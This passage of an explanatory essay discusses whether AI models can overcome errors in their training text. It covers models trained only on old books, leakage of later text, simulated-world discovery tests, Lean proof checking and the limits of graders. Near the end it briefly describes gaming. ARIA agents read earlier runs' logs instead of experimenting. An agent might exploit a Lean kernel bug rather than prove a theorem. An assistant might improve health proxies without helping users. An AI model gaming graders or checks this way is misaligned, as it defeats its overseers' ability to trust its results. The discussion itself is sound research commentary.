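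Hla's model may also have picked up modern ideas during its later training. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model under the name GPT-1900, reports that this training used answers freely written by modern language models. Even if those answers never mentioned relativity, they could have passed on modern ways of thinking about physics.

### Talkie and TypewriterLM

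Larger models trained only on old text now exist. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion weights (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Almost 98% of its 54 billion training tokens come from books in Harvard's library.

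Both teams measured how improbable their models found descriptions of historical events. They call this measure surprisingness:

surprisingness = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. Each time the model's probability for a description halves, −log₂ P rises by one. An 80-letter description with a probability of one in 2⁸⁰ therefore has a −log₂ P of 80, which divided by 80 bytes gives a score of 1.

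Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. The events' surprisingness to the model rose after its cutoff, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025. The period models' scores began to rise around their cutoffs, while those of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed nearly flat.

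When a model assigns low probability to descriptions of later events, that is good evidence that its training text came mostly from before the cutoff, but it does not test for false beliefs. A model trained on text from before 1930 would assign low probability to a description of a moon landing because the names and events are unfamiliar, whether or not the model reproduces any errors about the Moon. It could assign high probability to a false sentence about bad air and fever if old books were full of such sentences. To test for false beliefs, researchers would have to compare the probability of a true statement with that of the false one that people believed at the time.

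Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give their dates. They used 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could already answer, and Gemini then marked the period models' answers. In the table, a strict answer has the right year and correct information beyond what was in the question, while a relaxed one needs only the information. The last column gives scores on the easier part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions:

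| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

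(The first two percentage columns are for versions trained to answer questions. Most of the science scores are for versions without that training.)

Most of these models are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Hla's model scored not far above the roughly 25% that guessing would give on the science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model not much bigger than his, scored 77.4%. A model that did so poorly on school questions was unlikely to rediscover relativity, whatever the limits of learning from text.

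Part of the gap comes from the tests, which are in modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in an older style, for example by replacing cookies with biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Another part comes from the training text. Felin and Holweg give an estimate of 13 trillion tokens for modern models in early 2024, fifty times what talkie had. The software that turns pictures of old books' pages into text also makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on text transcribed by people. A simple cleaning program raised this to 70%.

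Talkie has one ability that is difficult to explain as mirroring what people wrote most often. Python, a modern programming language, did not exist in 1930, but when Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few example programs, it could sometimes write another short one that worked. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the function that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and the test counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. Still, the decoding function was a correct answer that could not have been in the training text. If talkie wrote the opposite of the majority view on a disputed question, that would be much stronger evidence against Felin and Holweg.

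### How later text gets in

Text from after the cutoff can end up in a period model's training data, which researchers call leakage. A version of talkie correctly answered that Franklin Roosevelt was US president in 1936 and named some of the laws he signed. The largest version also gave details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Some of this text comes from books with the wrong date in a library's catalogue, or old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series published over many years. The catalogue gave only the year each series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. Newer software for reading scanned pages makes fewer mistakes than the old kind, but it is built on modern AI, and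 Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

The low leakage rates in the table, less than 1% of later events, are weak evidence that little later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM gave strictly correct answers for only about 6% of events from before its cutoff, where it had plenty of text to learn from, so it could have picked up a good deal of later text and still failed most of the questions about it. The questions also covered famous events, so they would not reveal a leaked footnote about the cause of a disease.

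Leakage matters especially for tests of error correction because it makes a model look more independent than it is. Suppose a model with a cutoff of 1840 answers that cholera spreads through drinking water. Researchers could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had put together clues from reports of the time or learned it from a modern editor's note.

Modern knowledge can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues first post-trained talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, but if it also gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with modern medicine, the training would make talkie less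 likely to repeat the old errors that a historian wants to study.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building TypewriterLM's example answers from passages written before 1913. An answer could use only words from its passage and a short list of common words such as "the". This makes it much harder for modern ideas to get into the answers, though Claude still wrote some of the questions. Levine and colleagues hope to use period models as judges. These would be better at keeping answers true to their time, but they would share the errors of their period and couldn't be used to tell which answers were correct.

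### No test of old medicine yet

Levine and colleagues planned to release a bigger successor to talkie in the summer of 2026. There is no sign that they did, and *Time Machine Experiments*, published that September, still describes talkie as one of the largest period models. Later projects have trained models in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models with a cutoff of 1918, the larger of which has 349 million weights. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model for classical Chinese.

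Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of period models on the false medicine or science of their time. The closest is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. *Chronologic* takes most of its answers from 187 old texts and compares them with wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions of knowledge and inference, the period model talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer 44% of the time. A model with the same design but trained on modern web pages did so 34% of the time. After post-training, talkie's score fell to 25%. When the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than period models.

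*Chronologic* rewards answers that fit the period, so a model could score well by repeating an encyclopedia of 1897, including its mistakes. The test does not count those mistakes separately. The school science questions reward modern answers, but when a period model gets one wrong, the score does not show whether it reproduced an old theory or guessed.

A list of old errors can easily include some from the wrong period. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies modern models that play historical characters, and asks for 120 false statements that Charles Darwin would have believed in about 1882. Its examples include miasma theory, which many people still accepted then, and phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burned. Chemists had given up phlogiston before Darwin was born. A test of models trained only on old text would need to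 take its false statements from books from the relevant period.

The test would also need a dispute in which the published evidence already favoured the minority. The cholera debate is a good candidate. By 1856 Snow's comparison of the two water companies was in print, but most doctors still blamed bad air. Researchers could check text up to 1860 for footnotes added later, train a model on it, and compare the probabilities the model gives to water and air as the cause in many differently worded passages. They could then add Snow's tables to the passages and see whether the probabilities change. They would also need some disputes in which the minority was wrong, because a model that always favoured the minority view would pass the cholera test too.

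One existing model, TimeCapsuleLLM, comes close to the right time and place. It was trained on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875, which may well include arguments about miasma and the water supply. But when Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 events from before its cutoff, it got none fully right.

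## What changes when a model can run tests

A language model that has only old books cannot find out whether they are right. Many current models can write and run programs, operate simulated instruments or propose experiments for a laboratory. A model with these abilities can, in principle, discover that a claim in its training text is false.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems need this kind of contact with the world to get past human errors. They imagine training an agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, on the thought of an earlier period. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. One trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on those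 of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They say people moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and that an agent that cannot do the same becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Felin and Holweg drew a similar conclusion from Galileo's case, but Silver and Sutton also propose a remedy. The agents they describe would keep learning for months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would be "grounded", meaning they would come from the agent's surroundings. At present, an expert often scores a model's advice before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. For example, a panel of Paris doctors in 1825 would have marked down an assistant that advised against leeches, regardless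 of how the patients fared.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" takes its best examples from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

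Medicine fits that history less well. Doctors bled fever patients for centuries but had hardly any unbled patients to compare them with. Experience corrected errors about treatment mainly when someone set up, or happened to find, a situation in which rival explanations predicted different results.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

Somebody also has to think of an explanation before anyone can test it. Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models cannot do this. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that new scientific theories require.

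His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies fall alike whatever their mass. The one anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. This was reasonable, since an unknown planet, Neptune, had explained similar trouble with the orbit of Uranus. A program that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would have had very little error to reduce, and might also have posited Vulcan to explain the drift.

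Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. He thinks a model could probably derive Einstein's equations if given Einstein's assumptions, but doubts it could come up with the assumptions. He proposes giving models a kind of experience through simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

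Zahavy is right that a test cannot supply an explanation nobody has thought of. Koettlitz, for instance, correctly observed that sailors who ate fresh bear meat escaped scurvy, then blamed a poison in the preserved meat, which in fact lacked a nutrient. But "structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case, and Zahavy reports no experiment with a model. The inability of tests to supply new explanations also matters less for many errors in medicine, because correcting them required no idea as strange as curved space. By 1855 Snow had proposed that water spreads cholera, and other doctors had to decide whether he was right.

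### Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether models could find laws that contradict what they had read. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. The instruments behaved quite differently from those on Earth, so a model that relied on textbook science would make mistakes.

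The models worked through a system called Albert, which divides the job among several copies of the same model. One copy explores the world with the instruments. Another reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each. A third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment without changing the plan. The cycle repeats until the copy in charge submits a theory or 24 hours pass. If the log gets too long, a fifth copy condenses it.

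| Simulated world | Rules GPT-5.5 found | Rules Gemini 3.5 Flash found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Ecology | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |

ARIA's scoring was generous. It ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model had a 50% chance of finding each of five rules in any run, independently of the others, it would find 2.5 rules per run on average, but the best of its three runs would average about 3.4. ARIA also deducted nothing for false rules, so a doctor who blamed cholera on both dirty water and bad air would have scored as well as Snow, who blamed only the water.

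Even so, the chemistry result is good evidence that a model can propose and confirm rules that its training text contradicts. It does not refute Zahavy, because GPT-5.5 could run many experiments and see where its theory failed, whereas Einstein had almost no results that conflicted with Newton's theory. ARIA published the scores in June 2026 and reported a steep rise over the previous six months, so current models would probably do better.

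It is harder to tell how much the textbook knowledge interfered. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they do not end up in future training text, and it has not reported whether the models' wrong answers resembled the laws of Earth. It could measure the interference by adding equally complicated worlds that follow ordinary science and comparing the scores.

In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and sometimes read them instead of doing experiments. According to ARIA, this was not irrational, since old logs are useful evidence. But it meant that the runs were no longer independent, and a mistake in one log could have spread to later theories. The runs were then isolated from each other.

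A second experiment suggests that advice from earlier attempts does not help much either. Models mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material, and each trial reduced their score. In some versions, they could write their own software or pass on general strategies, but not specific recipes. Over 50 attempts per version, these options helped surprisingly little. ARIA lists outdated strategies among the problems that memory can cause. The students in Lille had a similar problem, because the theories they inherited narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

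### Proofs that a program can check

Tests are easiest to run in mathematics. Mathematicians also depend on testimony, because nobody can personally verify every result that new work needs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how they rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. A system called Lean can replace some of this trust. A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step is valid, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many people believe the theorem.

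On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

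Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. The count alone is weak evidence for checking, because three manuscripts picked at random would all lack code about one time in six. The better reason to trust checking is that Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a step that does not follow. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results in an earlier set, which OpenAI announced in August, had complete Lean proofs.

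A successful check establishes the theorem as written in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it has no correct proof.

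The opposite mistake, in which the code compiles but proves less than readers expect, is harder to notice. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper had "passed Lean" could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

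Some statements also depend on so many definitions that few people can check them. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of certain basic structures in algebra. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it.

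The kernel itself can contain mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, so users can check a proof several times. One of them, con-leche, comes with a consistency proof that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Another, con-ron, does the same job in a different programming language. De Moura expects any remaining bugs to be in the software that translates or runs the kernels, and two separate languages are unlikely to have the same bug. This is Condorcet's condition of independence, which is much easier to build into proof checkers than to find among textbooks.

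*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared in November. Mathematicians who wanted to check the proof turned to con-leche, which Breitner had just created.

### Why medicine is slower

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Con-leche can recheck Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds. The trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats needed about 1,500 patients and an average of ten months of follow-up to show that two drugs were killing people.

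Uncertain results also make it risky to generate ideas in bulk. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 treatments, of which ten work, and doctors run a trial of each. A working treatment has an 80% chance of passing its trial, and a useless one has a 5% chance. About eight working treatments and 50 useless ones pass, so most of the apparent successes are false. If doctors repeat the trials of those that passed, about six working treatments and two or three useless ones remain. This list is much better, but producing it takes more than a thousand trials. By contrast, a model can try a thousand bad proofs in Lean without adding a false theorem to the literature.

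Trials also face ethical limits, because a wrong treatment can kill the patient, while a wrong proof only wastes some computing time. Doctors are not allowed to give people a drug just to learn how much harm it does. They also hesitate to withhold a treatment that everyone believes in, even though that is often the treatment that most needs testing. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials take time, and suggest that this delay may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

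A model could search existing medical records much more quickly. It would have data on far more patients than Louis did and better statistical methods, but it would face the same difficulty, because doctors often choose treatments according to how ill a patient looks.

### Models in real laboratories

Experiments on cells or microbes are slower than proofs but faster and less dangerous than trials on people. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. The resulting system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results, with little human intervention.

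In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery from its own molecular biology laboratory. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, 950 Claude agents found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme in 21 hours of work. In this laboratory, the agents read and form conjectures, and human scientists run the experiments. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

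Some biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when somebody works out what it does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the same pattern. He often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned of it from those conversations. Anthropic denies this. Leakage in period models raises a similar problem, because a correct answer is poor evidence of independent discovery if it may have come from somebody else's work.

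It is hard to find a case from 2026 in which a model working with a real laboratory clearly overturned an expectation from the literature. Both groups presented their results as new findings, and biologists can learn a great deal about yeast or enzymes without giving up an old belief. For a convincing case, the researchers would have to record the expectation from the literature before the experiment, and another laboratory would have to repeat the surprising result.

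Zitnik writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". She proposes that scientists choose the experiments while an AI system keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would also make failures harder to forget, as Holmes wanted doctors' notes to do.

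### The grader stands between the model and the world

A model keeps what it learns from an experiment only if developers train it further on the result. In reinforcement learning, the world can affect the model's weights only through the scores a grader gives the model's attempts. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, and if it rewards a mistake, training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

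| Grader | What the score directly measures | How a false belief can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | what the expert finds convincing | the expert shares the belief |
| Stored answer | agreement with the answer key | the key contains the error |
| Another model | what that model rates highly | both models learned the same error |
| Lean kernel | whether the proof fits the statement in the code | the statement differs from the intended one |
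| Health sensor | a quantity such as heart rate | the treatment changes the reading but not the disease |
| Patient's recovery | whether the patient got better | most patients recover anyway |

The Lean kernel is probably the best grader on this list, but some people have wondered whether an agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner says he has not seen an agent do this unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

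Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are better than an expert's guess because the score comes after the action and depends partly on its effects. Their example is a health assistant that learns from a user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. But these measures are proxies, as the extra heartbeats were, and an assistant could improve all of them without making the user live longer.

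Even when recovery is measured directly, the assistant must vary its advice for training to correct a harmful recommendation. Suppose that 80% of users with some illness recover without treatment and 75% recover with a harmful remedy. If the assistant recommends the remedy to a random half of users, and they follow its advice, the scores amount to a randomised trial, and training will eventually discourage the remedy. Now suppose that the assistant has learned from old books to recommend it 99% of the time. Among 1,000 users, only about ten go without. Chance can easily move the recovery rate of ten people by ten percentage points or more, so a five-point difference would not show. The doctors who bled everyone had the same problem, because they had no untreated patients for comparison.

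Silver and Sutton suggest that developers could correct a bad reward over time using feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, much as people change the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system. They admit that this offers no guarantee. Feedback would help if users noticed the harm, as Edinburgh doctors did when typhus patients fainted after losing a few ounces of blood. It would have failed in the same city in 1817, when patients with relapsing fever felt better soon after bleeding and would probably have rated the treatment highly.
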